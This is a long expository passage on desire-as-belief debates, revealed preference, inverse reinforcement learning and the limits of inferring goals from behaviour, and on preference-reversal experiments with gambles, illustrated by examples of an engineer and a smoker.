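Lewis intended the thesis to hold for a rational person at all times, including after she learns something new. If the engineer learns that the job is hers, her desire for it should therefore equal her new credence that having it is good, which is C(Å | A). But V(A) was an average over cases in which she gets the job, and learning that she has got it doesn't change their relative probabilities. So V(A) stays where it was, provided that she doesn't change her mind about how good each complete outcome is. Lewis's critics call this premise Invariance. It follows that V(A) equals both C(Å) and C(Å | A),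 and hence that

C(Å | A) = C(Å).

In other words, A and Å must be independent, so that getting the job is no evidence about whether it would be good to get it. They might be independent for her today, but ordinary learning can change that. Suppose she thinks A and Å each have a probability of 1/2 and are independent, as the thesis requires. A member of the appointments panel whom she trusts then tells her only that either she has got the job or she has missed out on something good. This amounts to "A or Å", which excludes one of the four possibilities, that A and Å are both false.

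| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| She gets the job, and that would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She gets the job, and that would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She doesn't get it, and it would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She doesn't get it, and it would not have been good | 1/4 | 0 |

Her credence that the job would be good, C(Å), has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. But C(Å | A) is still 1/2, because the two cases in which she gets the job are still equally probable. Her desire for the job, V(A), depends only on those two cases, so according to decision theory it is also still 1/2. According to the thesis, it should now be 2/3.

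Weakening the thesis so that desire need only roughly match belief, or be proportional to it, doesn't help. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, point out that changes of credence like this one can leave desire far above or far below belief. Lewis concluded that we should give up the thesis and keep decision theory.

### How good it would be if it happened

The panel member's remark made the engineer more confident that the job would be good only by making it more probable that she had missed out on a good job. In deciding how much to want the job, she should presumably consider the cases in which she gets it. *Defending desire-as-belief* (Price 1989) therefore replaces the thesis with V(A) = C(Å | A). In the example, both sides equal 1/2 before and after the remark.

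Lewis accepted that his proof doesn't refute Price's formula. *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (Campbell, 2017) reconstructs him as answering that the formula amounts to V(A) = C(G | A), where G is a single proposition that something objectively good happens. All rational people would then desire a thing to the extent that it made G probable, so two of them with the same evidence and starting beliefs could never want different things. Lewis called this anti-Humeanism "but not the right form", and did not try to refute it.

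Campbell answers that each person could have her own G, so that rational people could still differ. This avoids the uniformity, but a Humean will ask what makes a particular G hers. If it is hers because it summarises what she ultimately wants, then her desires determine what counts as good for her, and the Humean can accept the whole account.

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, allows for degrees of goodness. A rational person, he argues, desires a thing to the extent of its expected goodness:

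V(A) = Σ i × C(Gᵢ | A),

where Gᵢ says that the world is good to degree i. If the engineer thinks that taking the council job gives her a 70 per cent chance of an outcome worth 7 and a 30 per cent chance of one worth 4, she should desire it to degree 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.1.

Degrees of desire raise a problem for the simple thesis that is independent of Lewis's proof. Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, imagine that you are out sailing with two friends, Ann and Bob, when both fall overboard. You are almost certain that it would be good if Ann were saved, and about as certain that it would be good if both were. But you want both saved about twice as strongly. The simple thesis cannot allow this, because a credence close to 1 cannot double. If your credences were 0.9 for Ann and 0.95 for both, the thesis implies that you would hardly want Bob saved once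 Ann had been. This seems to me the most persuasive case against the simple thesis, because it needs no assumption about how people learn. How much we want something should depend only on how good we estimate it to be, not on how confident we are that it is good.

Broome's formula deals easily with Ann and Bob, but it doesn't settle the original dispute. He thinks that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept it, and that they differ over what ultimately makes a world good, which for a Humean is people's desires. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, adds that in Broome's version the beliefs that motivate are beliefs about how good complete outcomes are. Anti-Humeans naturally want more, such as an account of how believing that it would be good to give this money to charity can move someone to give it. The formula may also have its own triviality problem. Nissan-Rozen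 (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that, except in trivial cases, it is incompatible with three other conditions he considers reasonable.

### Changing what "good" means, or what she can learn

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but point out that it requires Å to stay the same proposition while the engineer's credences change. It may not if "good" is indexical, like "here", so that what it refers to depends on who is speaking and when. G. E. Moore described a view of this kind, on which "the council job would be good" means roughly "I approve of my getting the council job". When the engineer's attitudes change, the same sentence then expresses a different proposition. The old proposition now has probability 2/3, but the new one could have probability 1/2, which would match her desire exactly.

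Lewis foresaw this move and thought it "too easy". If V and C take suitable values, there is always some proposition whose probability equals the strength of the desire, but that doesn't entitle us to say the proposition is about what is good. Hájek and Pettit reply that the move succeeds even if it is easy. But if "good" just reports the speaker's approval, the engineer and her husband don't contradict each other when she says the council job would be good and he says it wouldn't. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who assume their minds work alike can treat a difference in approval as a sign that one of them has gone wrong.

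On Moore's version, the engineer cannot use her belief about what is good to correct her desire, because the belief is about her own approval. Hájek and Pettit's version for "right" is more promising. They suggest that the right option for a person might be the one with the greatest expected goodness according to her own credences. Goodness can then remain a fixed standard while only the expectations vary from person to person, so the engineer could still be wrong about how much her evenings matter.

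Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, keep "good" fixed and describe each possible world by a factual state and an evaluative state. They consider people whose credences in the two are independent. Purely factual news then never changes such a person's beliefs about value, and the thesis survives any factual learning. "A or Å" mixes fact and value, so it doesn't count as purely factual news. Williams similarly doubts whether every proposition is something a person could learn on its own.

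This shows that the thesis can be consistent in nontrivial cases, which is all Bradley and List claim for the construction. But the construction fits the engineer's case poorly. People do make arch remarks like the panel member's, and a theory of rational desire ought to cover someone who hears one. The construction also works best for complete factual descriptions of the world, and Bradley and List themselves think the thesis is least objectionable when restricted to those. "The council gives her the job" is not a complete description. Whether it would be good depends partly on the hours, which she could learn about.

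Where facts and values are correlated, Bradley and List reject Invariance, the premise that learning A leaves the desire for A unchanged. In their example, people who are good at the high jump and poor at the 100 metres may prefer that athletic merit depend mostly on jumping, but prefer the opposite on learning that they will sprint well. Stefánsson and Bradley have a more general objection to the premise. In Jeffrey's theory, V(A) measures how welcome the news of A would be, and A is no longer news once a person is certain of it. If the neutral point stays at zero, as Jeffrey had it, V(A) moves towards zero as A becomes certain.

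That is a fair objection to Lewis's use of Jeffrey's theory, but it does little to support the thesis. The engineer who signs her contract on Monday can't be thrilled by the same news on Tuesday, though she still thinks just as well of the job. Stefánsson and Bradley accept that the numbers can change while her ranking of outcomes stays the same. They also reject the simple thesis themselves, because of the Ann and Bob example.

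Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, suggest measuring desire by causal decision theory, which weights outcomes by what an action would bring about rather than what it is evidence for. Lewis's proof then fails as he stated it, because learning A can change the causal measure of A. Williams restores a version of the proof for people who know the relevant chances, at least on some standard formulations of the causal theory. The case of Ann and Bob is a problem for the simple thesis on both causal and evidential decision theory.

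### How much the theorem rules out

Lewis's theorem shows that, given its assumptions about learning, no fixed rule can assign to every proposition A another proposition Å so that, whatever a rational person learns, her desire for A equals her credence in Å. This is a problem for the ideal of a person whose motives match her judgements, if how much she wants a thing must match how sure she is that it is good. Williams, drawing on Graham Oddie's work, worries that the match would be fragile, because she might achieve it and then lose it through a small piece of news.

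The theorem doesn't rule out desires that respond correctly to reasons. It doesn't affect Price's or Broome's formula, and on either one a person's desires can fail to match her beliefs about the good. The engineer's table fits Broome's formula, because each total estimates how good a job would be if she took it. Stampe and Oddie also avoid the theorem, because they take a desire to be an appearance of goodness rather than a belief.

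It also doesn't show that Humeans are right about reasons. Stefánsson and Bradley point out that the thesis is about rational people, and that Humeans like Michael Smith can accept it. If the thesis were about people in general, the example of the smoker would be enough to refute it without a proof.

The theorem and the drowning friends example matter in practice to anyone who asks people what they judge good. The engineer could give very different answers to "How sure are you that the council job would be good?" and "How good would it be if you took it?", and we can use only her answer to the second to judge whether her desire for the job is as strong as it should be.

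## What choices can and cannot reveal

An observer who has only a record of the engineer's choices can't ask her how good either job would be. Economists can still learn a good deal from such records by using results called representation theorems.

The simplest theorem concerns a finite list of options. Suppose that a person can rank any two of them, and that if she ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C. Then some ordinal utility function u represents her ranking. One such function sets u(A) to the number of options she ranks no higher than A. For the smoker, who ranks cigarettes above patches and patches above going without, the scores are 3, 2 and 1. If we know what a person would pick from every possible set of these options, and her picks satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, we can derive such a ranking from them. She then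 always picks the available option with the highest score.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also covers gambles. Suppose the smoker is indifferent between getting patches for certain and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of cigarettes and a 40 per cent chance of going without. Patches then score 0.6 on a scale where going without is 0 and cigarettes are 1. This score describes which gambles she would accept, and doesn't mean that patches give her 60 per cent as much pleasure as cigarettes.

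A representation theorem shows that a person chooses as if she were maximising a function, u. She need not consult u, and u need not reflect her pleasure or her values. The man who turns on radios has such a function too. Describing people as maximising rather than minimising is also a convention, since anyone who always picks the option with the highest u also picks the one with the lowest −u. Nobody would describe the smoker as seeking the lowest score, but her choices don't rule this out.

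Newer theorems do not assume that people know their options perfectly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) considers people who must spend effort to learn about their options. It gives linear inequalities that a person's actions satisfy if and only if they are consistent with maximising utility, taking that effort into account. Many utility functions can satisfy the same inequalities, so the method returns a set of candidates.

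### Romeo's beliefs

The philosopher Daniel Hausman pointed out that Romeo's suicide doesn't show that he preferred death to a life with Juliet. She was alive, so he could have had that life, but he believed she was dead. Inferring his preference from his choice requires knowing what he believed.

The same difficulty arises in less dramatic cases. Suppose two people each get 12 points of pleasure from smoking. The first thinks it carries a 10 per cent chance of lung cancer, which he would count as a loss of 100 points. The second puts the chance at 50 per cent but would count the loss as 20. Both expect to lose 10 points, so both smoke, and both would quit at the same price. If a doctor then convinces them that the chance is 15 per cent, the first expects to lose 15 points and quits, while the second expects to lose only 3 and has more reason to smoke than before. No one could have predicted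 this difference from their earlier purchases.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods for inferring preferences from choices people make over time. The analyst must account for what a person finds rewarding, what she expects each action to lead to, and how heavily she discounts the future. Different reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and analysts often assume a value for the discount factor.

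Estimating preferences from choices can still be worthwhile. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied too little for anyone to predict the effect of a lower one from past sales alone. Gillingham and colleagues estimated drivers' preferences under the high tax and used the estimates to simulate other tax policies. According to Rawat and Rust, the simulations showed that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax would benefit most citizens, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon emissions. That prediction is only as reliable as the assumptions about what drivers believed and wanted.

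### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who would like an apple but leaves the last one in the basket out of politeness. If the basket held two apples, he would take one. Adding a second apple reverses his choice between an apple and nothing, which violates the weak axiom even though his behaviour is sensible.

In Sen's other example, an acquaintance invites you to tea. You might accept if the only alternative is going home, but go home if he also offers cocaine. The extra option changes your choice by changing what you believe about him.

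An economist can restore consistency by describing the options more finely, so that "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different options. That seems right for the polite guest. But if every change of menu may create new options, no choices could be inconsistent, and we would learn nothing from the axiom. Somebody has to decide which differences matter, and that requires knowing why the guest left the apple.

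Sen's essay "Rational Fools" (1977) distinguishes two reasons for considering other people. A person acts from sympathy if other people's suffering makes him feel worse and he helps partly for that reason. He acts from commitment if he does what he thinks is right even though he expects that another option would leave him better off. Sen tells of two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and is upset when he takes the large one. The second asks which apple the first would have taken. When the first says the smaller one, the second replies that he has no reason to complain, since that is the apple he got.

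The first boy's annoyance makes sense if he would have taken the small apple out of commitment. He wanted the large one and would have given it up only because the choice was his. Hausman treats a preference as a comparison based on everything the person considers relevant, so he would count the boy's manners as part of the boy's preference. That keeps choice close to preference, but we can no longer assume that getting what the boy prefers makes him better off.

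### Norma's wish

The boy would have been happier if somebody had handed him the large apple. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky examine this possibility in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (2024), using an example from Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin. A woman called Norma has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She always splits it equally because she can't bear being responsible for leaving her friend with nothing, but she secretly wishes that someone would take the decision away from her and give her all of it.

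Letting Norma choose between dividing the money and having a third party give it all to her would not reveal this wish. She would be responsible for picking the third party, so she would still choose to split the money. Bernheim and colleagues call this the Non-Comparability Problem. Norma sees an outcome she chooses as different from the same outcome imposed by a government, and she can't choose the imposed one without becoming responsible for it.

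An early version of the paper gives a formula for preferences like Norma's. Let u(x) be how much she wants the division x for its own sake, and v(x) how virtuous it is. If she chooses x from a set of possible divisions X, her utility is

U(X, x) = u(x) − [max v(y) − v(x)],

where the maximum is over every division y in X. The bracket is a penalty for choosing anything but the most virtuous division. Suppose that keeping everything has u = 10 and v = 0, while splitting equally has u = 5 and v = 8. If she can do either, keeping everything gives her 10 − 8 = 2 and splitting gives her 5, so she splits. If the government simply assigns the division, there is no penalty, and she gets 10 from having everything and 5 from having half.

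Norma's choices reveal only the sum u + v, which is 10 for keeping everything and 13 for splitting. A generous woman with u = 10 for keeping everything, u = 13 for splitting and no sense of guilt would choose as Norma does, though she would be sorry to find all the money in her account. More generally, if we add to a person's utility any amount W(X) that depends only on the set X of available options, she will still make the same choice from every set. Her choices therefore can't show whether she is better off with one set of options than with another.

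Bernheim and colleagues ran an online experiment to test how much the problem matters in practice. The 2,740 participants divided money with another person or had a computer divide it for them. They reported how much guilt, pride, satisfaction and other feelings they expected from each outcome, and the researchers used their choices to estimate how much each feeling mattered to them. By this measure, participants were better off when a computer assigned a division, with no mention of alternatives, than when they chose the same division themselves. The difference was larger for less equal divisions, so choices exaggerated how much people wanted equality, in some cases enough to reverse the order of the divisions.

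Guilt about choosing may be only part of the explanation. In one version, participants were told what else the computer could have picked, and they then valued the less equal division the same whoever had picked it. Merely knowing about a more profitable alternative seems to have bothered them. The method also takes its weights from choices, so it corrects for feelings about choosing but doesn't test whether the choices were wise. For the smoker, it would presumably give a large weight to relief from craving.

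### Inferring goals from behaviour

Engineers face similar problems when they want a machine to do something they can't specify, such as scrambling an egg. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, the machine watches people and infers a reward function, which represents their goals by giving outcomes numerical scores. A person's actions move her between situations, and her policy specifies what she does in each one. The analyst looks for a reward function R under which this policy does well. The usual measure is the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where Rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ is below 1.

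The method can work on a very large scale. Rawat and Rust cite a model that learned drivers' preferences about traffic, distance, hills and scenery from 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Most drivers presumably take routes they think are good, so their choices are a fair guide to their judgement.

To infer rewards from behaviour, an analyst needs a model of how rewards produce behaviour. Analysts sometimes assume that people act optimally, but more often they allow for mistakes by using the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ). Q is the action's expected total reward, assuming the person acts well afterwards, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. If Q is one point higher for smoking than for waiting, the model predicts that a person will smoke about 73 per cent of the time when β is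 1 and about 95 per cent of the time when β is 3.

Economists derive the same formula by assuming that a person makes no mistakes. As Rawat and Rust explain, she always picks the best option, but her tastes vary from moment to moment in ways the observer can't see. If someone smokes on 73 mornings out of 100, she may have made a mistake by not smoking on the other 27, or she may not have wanted a cigarette.

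Even with the right model, several reward functions fit the same behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that, if the analyst knows the environment and the discount factor, behaviour determines the reward function only up to a term that depends on the person's situation. For example, a scheme might award 950 points for quitting smoking for good and deduct 50 points every year afterwards. At a discount factor of 0.95 a year, the deductions come to 50 × (0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 950, which cancels the award. The scheme then makes no difference to what anyone does, so an observer could never tell whether it was part of a person's goals, but this is harmless as long as 0.95 is the right discount factor.

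### Four accounts of one smoker

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if the analyst doesn't know how rational the person is. They define a planner as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of a person's rationality and biases. A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. The analyst has to infer both the planner and the reward function from the policy. The table gives four compatible pairs for a smoker who lights up whenever a packet is within reach.

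| Planner | Score for smoking | Score for going without |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: does whatever scores highest | 1 | 0 |
| Perfectly anti-rational: does whatever scores lowest | −1 | 0 |
| Habitual: smokes whatever the scores are | 0 | 0 |
| Impulsive: gives in to cravings, otherwise does whatever scores highest | 0 | 1 |

Four accounts could explain why someone smokes. The rational smoker likes smoking. The anti-rational smoker hates it and always does what she hates. The habitual smoker doesn't care either way. The impulsive smoker cares about her health but can't resist a packet in front of her. Anyone who had talked to the smoker would choose the last account.

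Watching her for longer would not settle the matter. Suppose that she always turns down a cheap carton of cigarettes that would arrive in a week, when she has no craving. The impulsive account predicts this, but the rational account fits equally well if we add a point for turning down cartons, the anti-rational account fits if we subtract one, and the habitual account fits if she has a habit of turning them down. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add no information.

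In their first theorem, they prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof, which they call trivial, uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π. The smoker's behaviour is therefore compatible with her caring only about her stamp collection. They also prove in the same theorem that for any planner and any policy it can produce, some reward function makes the planner produce that policy.

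This matters to anyone who wants to help her. Using a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever a helper does, his conduct is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function that he can't rule out. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a related limit. Suppose that two smokers leave identical records, but one would like a helper to buy her cigarettes and the other would like him to throw hers away. Any procedure that uses only these records, however many years they cover, must treat the two smokers alike. Its probabilities of being right about each smoker therefore add up to at most 1, so for at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

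### Why the simplest account may be the wrong one

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity favours the wrong accounts here, even though the anti-rational smoker looks contrived. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Running the planner in any compatible pair on its reward function reproduces the smoker's behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than a description of that behaviour. The first three accounts are all close to this minimum complexity, because each adds only a line or two to the description. The rational account gives one point to whatever she does and nothing to anything else. The habitual account repeats the description and sets every score to zero.

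The impulsive account probably is not, because it has to specify how strong her cravings are, when they strike and how much they distort her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a conjecture. One of their arguments is that biases are irregular. In one experiment, an irrelevant number affected what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine, and a full account of those people would have to include that difference. They also point out that people disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, so an account that matches one person's judgement contains information that is not in the behaviour.

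The other result doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of every reward in a compatible pair and have the planner pursue the opposite of what it pursued before, the behaviour stays the same. The program is little or no longer, because finding the lowest score takes no more work than finding the highest. So even if the impulsive account were the simplest of all, another account would be about as simple, in which the smoker longs to ruin her health and resists doing so only when she has no craving.

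All this assumes a reasonable programming language. A language could be designed so that the single symbol 0 stood for the impulsive account, which would make that account the simplest, but the designer would already have to know the answer. Measures of complexity that also count running time don't solve the problem either.

### Assumptions that settle the question

People do work out each other's goals from behaviour, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. For example, most people assume that nobody is perfectly anti-rational, which rules out the second row of the table. Such assumptions can't come from observing behaviour alone, a result Armstrong and Mindermann compare with Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

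One could build known biases into the model used to infer preferences. Owain Evans and colleagues did this for short-sighted planning and for impatience that grows as a reward comes closer, inferring people's preferences and biases together. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that Gong and Zhang proposed a method for inferring a person's goals and mistaken beliefs together. A bias can even help the observer if the observer models it correctly. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan and colleagues, a rational person avoids a hole whichever of two prizes is larger, so her behaviour reveals nothing about the prizes. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger prize, so the observer can tell which it is.

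Another approach is to learn the biases from data, as Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to do in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). Armstrong and Mindermann describe such work as relying on the assumptions that people are close to noisily rational and that the system can learn how they plan from examples. If we knew what the smoker was trying to do in some other task, we could see how she falls short there and expect her to fall short with cigarettes in the same way. We would have to test whether, for example, impatience at a card game carries over to smoking.

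### When the model is slightly wrong

No model of a person is exactly right, so it matters how much a small error affects the result. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that an analyst who assumes optimal behaviour has no guarantee of a correct result if the assumption is wrong in any way. But an analyst who assumes the Boltzmann model can still identify the best course of action if the person takes every action occasionally and takes the best one most often. The impulsive smoker doesn't meet this condition, because with a packet in reach she usually takes the option that scores lower. To recover her full ranking of policies, the analyst can be wrong only about β.

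Hong and colleagues were more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). They showed that, under certain assumptions, a more accurate model of a person always gives a more accurate reward function. In simulations with various biases, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward when those assumptions were likely to hold.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists, and leave open whether another key condition typically holds. Skalse and Abate measured errors on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies alike. If the analyst's discount factor is wrong by any amount, the error can be close to 0.5, which means the inferred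 goals are almost unrelated to the real ones. A slightly wrong model of what actions lead to can cause an equally large error.

The quitting scheme helps to explain this. At a discount factor of 0.95, the later deductions exactly cancelled the 950 points. At 0.96 they come to 1,200, so quitting loses her 250 points. An analyst who uses 0.95 for a smoker whose real factor is 0.96 can't tell whether the scheme is among her goals, though it would matter a great deal to her. Bringing the two factors closer together doesn't help, because a larger scheme would do just as much damage.

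But nobody has goals like that. These are worst-case results, and Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid them, provided that the true one remains. That seems reasonable for cigarettes or commuting, but a list of plausible goals is another assumption that doesn't come from behaviour. Leaving something off the list can do harm. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a proof by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, under certain assumptions, pursuing a reward function that omits some of what matters can lead to arbitrarily bad results.

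The standard models also assume that the person already knows how to get what she wants. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning how, and whose early choices are therefore poor evidence of what they want. A woman in her first week on nicotine patches may put them on wrongly, sleep badly and go back to cigarettes, but this doesn't show that she prefers smoking to a patch that works.

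### Statements and inner workings

The obvious remedy is to ask the smoker what she wants. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* notes that reliable statements or interventions can distinguish two people with identical records. If one smoker says she wants to quit and the other says she doesn't, the helper knows what to do for each.

Saying "I want to quit" is something a person does, so it is formally part of her policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it too. The anti-rational smoker, who acts against her own desires, might say it because, for example, she hates telling the truth about herself. To treat the statement as reliable evidence of her judgement, we have to assume that people mostly mean what they say about what they want. This assumption is much safer than the premise that people always choose what they judge best, but the smoker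 may still tell her doctor what he wants to hear.

We might also look at how a person reaches her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want to win his money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have taken his confidence to mean that he has the winning hand. She makes the same bet in both cases, although her goals are opposite. If we could see whether she was relying on the cards or on Bob's manner, we could tell which goal she had. We could check this in a computer program by looking at its code, but for a human player we would first need to know which brain activity represented the cards and which represented Bob.

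## Laboratory choices that change with the question

Most methods for inferring goals from behaviour assume that a person has one ranking of her options, however hard it is to recover. Around 1970, psychologists began to test this assumption by asking people about the same options in two different ways. Many people gave answers that no single ranking could produce.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

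Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets like this one:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% to win $4 | 1% to lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% to win $16 | 67% to lose $2 | $3.94 |

The bets are worth almost the same on average, so it would be reasonable to prefer either. But suppose a student chooses the safer bet, then says she would sell it for $3.80 and the long shot for no less than $6. Psychologists call this a preference reversal, because she puts a higher price on the bet she turned down.

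A participant who prefers a safer bet to a long shot, but puts a higher price on the long shot, could lose money. An experimenter could sell her the long shot for $6, let her swap it for the safer bet, and buy the safer bet back for $3.80. She would then have no bet and $2.20 less than before, and the experimenter could start again. Economists call this a money pump.

In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose between imaginary bets. After about an hour of other work, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these students, 127 (73 per cent) reversed every time they had chosen the safer bet, by putting a higher price on the long shot. They had also rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, and the ratings were just as high for the choices they later reversed, so they were not simply indifferent between the bets.

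In the second experiment, 74 students named the highest price they would pay for each bet. In the third, an experimenter took 14 students through the procedure one at a time, for real money. Each student made every choice and set every price three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded him of his earlier answers and urged him to reconsider. The next table adds a later experiment in a casino. Each percentage is a share of the times people chose the bet in question.

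| Experiment | Prices | Stakes | Chose safer bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Selling | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| Second | Buying | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| Third | Selling | Real | 56% | 11% |
| Casino | Selling | Real | 81% | 10% |

Buying prices produced fewer reversals because people ask more for a bet they own than they would pay for it, and the gap was much larger for long shots. In the first experiment, students asked an average of $3.56 more for a long shot than it was worth, while in the second they offered 4 cents less. Utility theory does not predict fewer reversals with buying prices. It allows some, because paying for a bet reduces what a person stands to gain from it, but it allows none with selling prices.

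The experimenter interviewed 11 of the 14 students in the third experiment and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did after hearing how the money pump worked. Two refused to change anything and insisted their answers reflected how they felt. Another student said his assessment of the long shot had changed when he priced it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something".

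### Professional gamblers and losing bets

Critics could reasonably ask whether people with more gambling experience would do the same. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, ran the experiment on the balcony of the Four Queens casino in downtown Las Vegas, with a professional dealer and a roulette wheel. Over ten weeks, 44 people completed the game, which took between one and four hours. Seven were casino dealers, and the others included a mathematician and a sheep rancher. They played with their own money, mostly for 5 or 10 cents a chip, and one lost $82.75.

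The dealer gave players a reason to state honest prices. After a player named a price, the dealer spun the wheel to produce a random offer. If the offer was at least as high as the price, the player sold the bet for the amount of the offer, and otherwise played the bet. A player who would be happy with 10 chips but asks for 15 can't raise the offer by doing so. She only misses the chance to sell for 10 to 14 chips. (The third laboratory experiment used a similar method.)

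The players chose the safer bet 229 times and gave the long shot the higher price on 185 of those occasions. They also chose between pairs of losing bets. They took the long shot 112 times, and on 85 of those occasions they later offered to pay more to get out of it than to get out of the other bet. This result rules out the explanations that players habitually ask for too much or that they overprice bets because they enjoy playing them, since either habit would make them pay less to avoid a long shot. The evidence from losing bets is a little weaker than the rest because the analysis left out 182 of 530 pairs, mostly those in which the player had treated one bet as attractive and the other as unattractive.

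### Random mistakes

People also make mistakes, particularly when they have to price dozens of bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether mistakes alone could explain the reversals in the laboratory. Let p be the probability that a person really prefers the safer bet, and suppose people get their own preferences the wrong way round at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Let a be the share of responses that favour the safer bet both times, d the share that favour the long shot both times, b the share that choose the safer bet but price the long shot higher, and c the share that do the opposite. It follows that

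p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / (a + d − b − c).

In the first experiment, a was 0.085, b was 0.425, c was 0.031 and d was 0.459, so the right-hand side is about 0.29. But p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, when p is one half, so no combination of error rates can produce these results. The other two laboratory experiments also gave values above 0.25.

Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people use different methods to price bets and to choose between them. To price an attractive bet, people start from the prize and adjust downwards for the chance of losing, but not by enough. A long shot's prize is so large that this leaves its price much too high. People have no such starting point when they choose between two bets. The second experiment supports this explanation. The larger the long shot's prize was relative to the other bet's, the more students priced the long shot higher (the correlation across 49 pairs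 was 0.55), but the size of the prize had practically no relation to which bet they chose (−0.03). The size of the possible losses affected their choices but not their prices. Eye-tracking research has since found that the task also changes how much attention people give to amounts and to probabilities.

### Two economists try to get rid of the effect

Economists at first had reason to hope that the effect was an artefact of psychologists' methods. David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show this in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). Their list of possible explanations included weak incentives, indifference and confusion. It also included the fact that the experimenters were psychologists, since students know that psychologists deceive people and may answer accordingly.

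Grether and Plott paid one group of students a flat fee, while another group played for real money on one of their decisions, drawn at random. Without incentives, students who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot 56 per cent of the time. With incentives, they did so 70 per cent of the time. This increase may not mean that money makes people less consistent, because fewer students chose the safer bet in the group with incentives, and the rate counts only those who did. But incentives did not eliminate the reversal, and Collins and James (2015) confirm that it survived Grether and Plott's changes in method.

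Charles Holt in 1986, and Edi Karni and Zvi Safra in 1987, pointed out that the random-offer method rewards honest prices only if people treat one gamble nested inside another as expected utility theory says they should, and many people don't. A student could therefore have one consistent ranking of the bets and still name prices that don't match it.

### Circular choices or wrong prices

A reversal can arise because the student's choices are intransitive, going round in a circle, or because her prices do not match her choices. To tell these causes apart in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990), Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman added a third option, an amount of cash fixed in advance, and asked people to choose between the cash and each bet.

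Suppose the student who prefers the safer bet, but prices it at $3.80 and the long shot at $6, can also choose $5. Her prices imply that she would choose the long shot over $5, and $5 over the safer bet. If she does, her prices are accurate but her choices are circular, because she also prefers the safer bet to the long shot. If she takes $5 over the long shot, she has priced the long shot too high. The table lists all four possibilities and the share of reversals in each.

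| Cash or long shot? | Cash or safer bet? | Diagnosis | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | Cash | Circular choices | 10% |
| Cash | Cash | Long shot priced too high | 66% |
| Long shot | Safer bet | Safer bet priced too low | 6% |
| Cash | Safer bet | Both prices wrong | 18% |

Most reversals therefore came from overpricing long shots, as the starting-point explanation predicts. The experiment also avoided the technical objection because it did not need random offers to give participants a reason to price the bets in the right order. Participants knew that for any pair drawn for real play, they would play either the bet they had chosen or the one they had priced higher, so only the order of their prices mattered.

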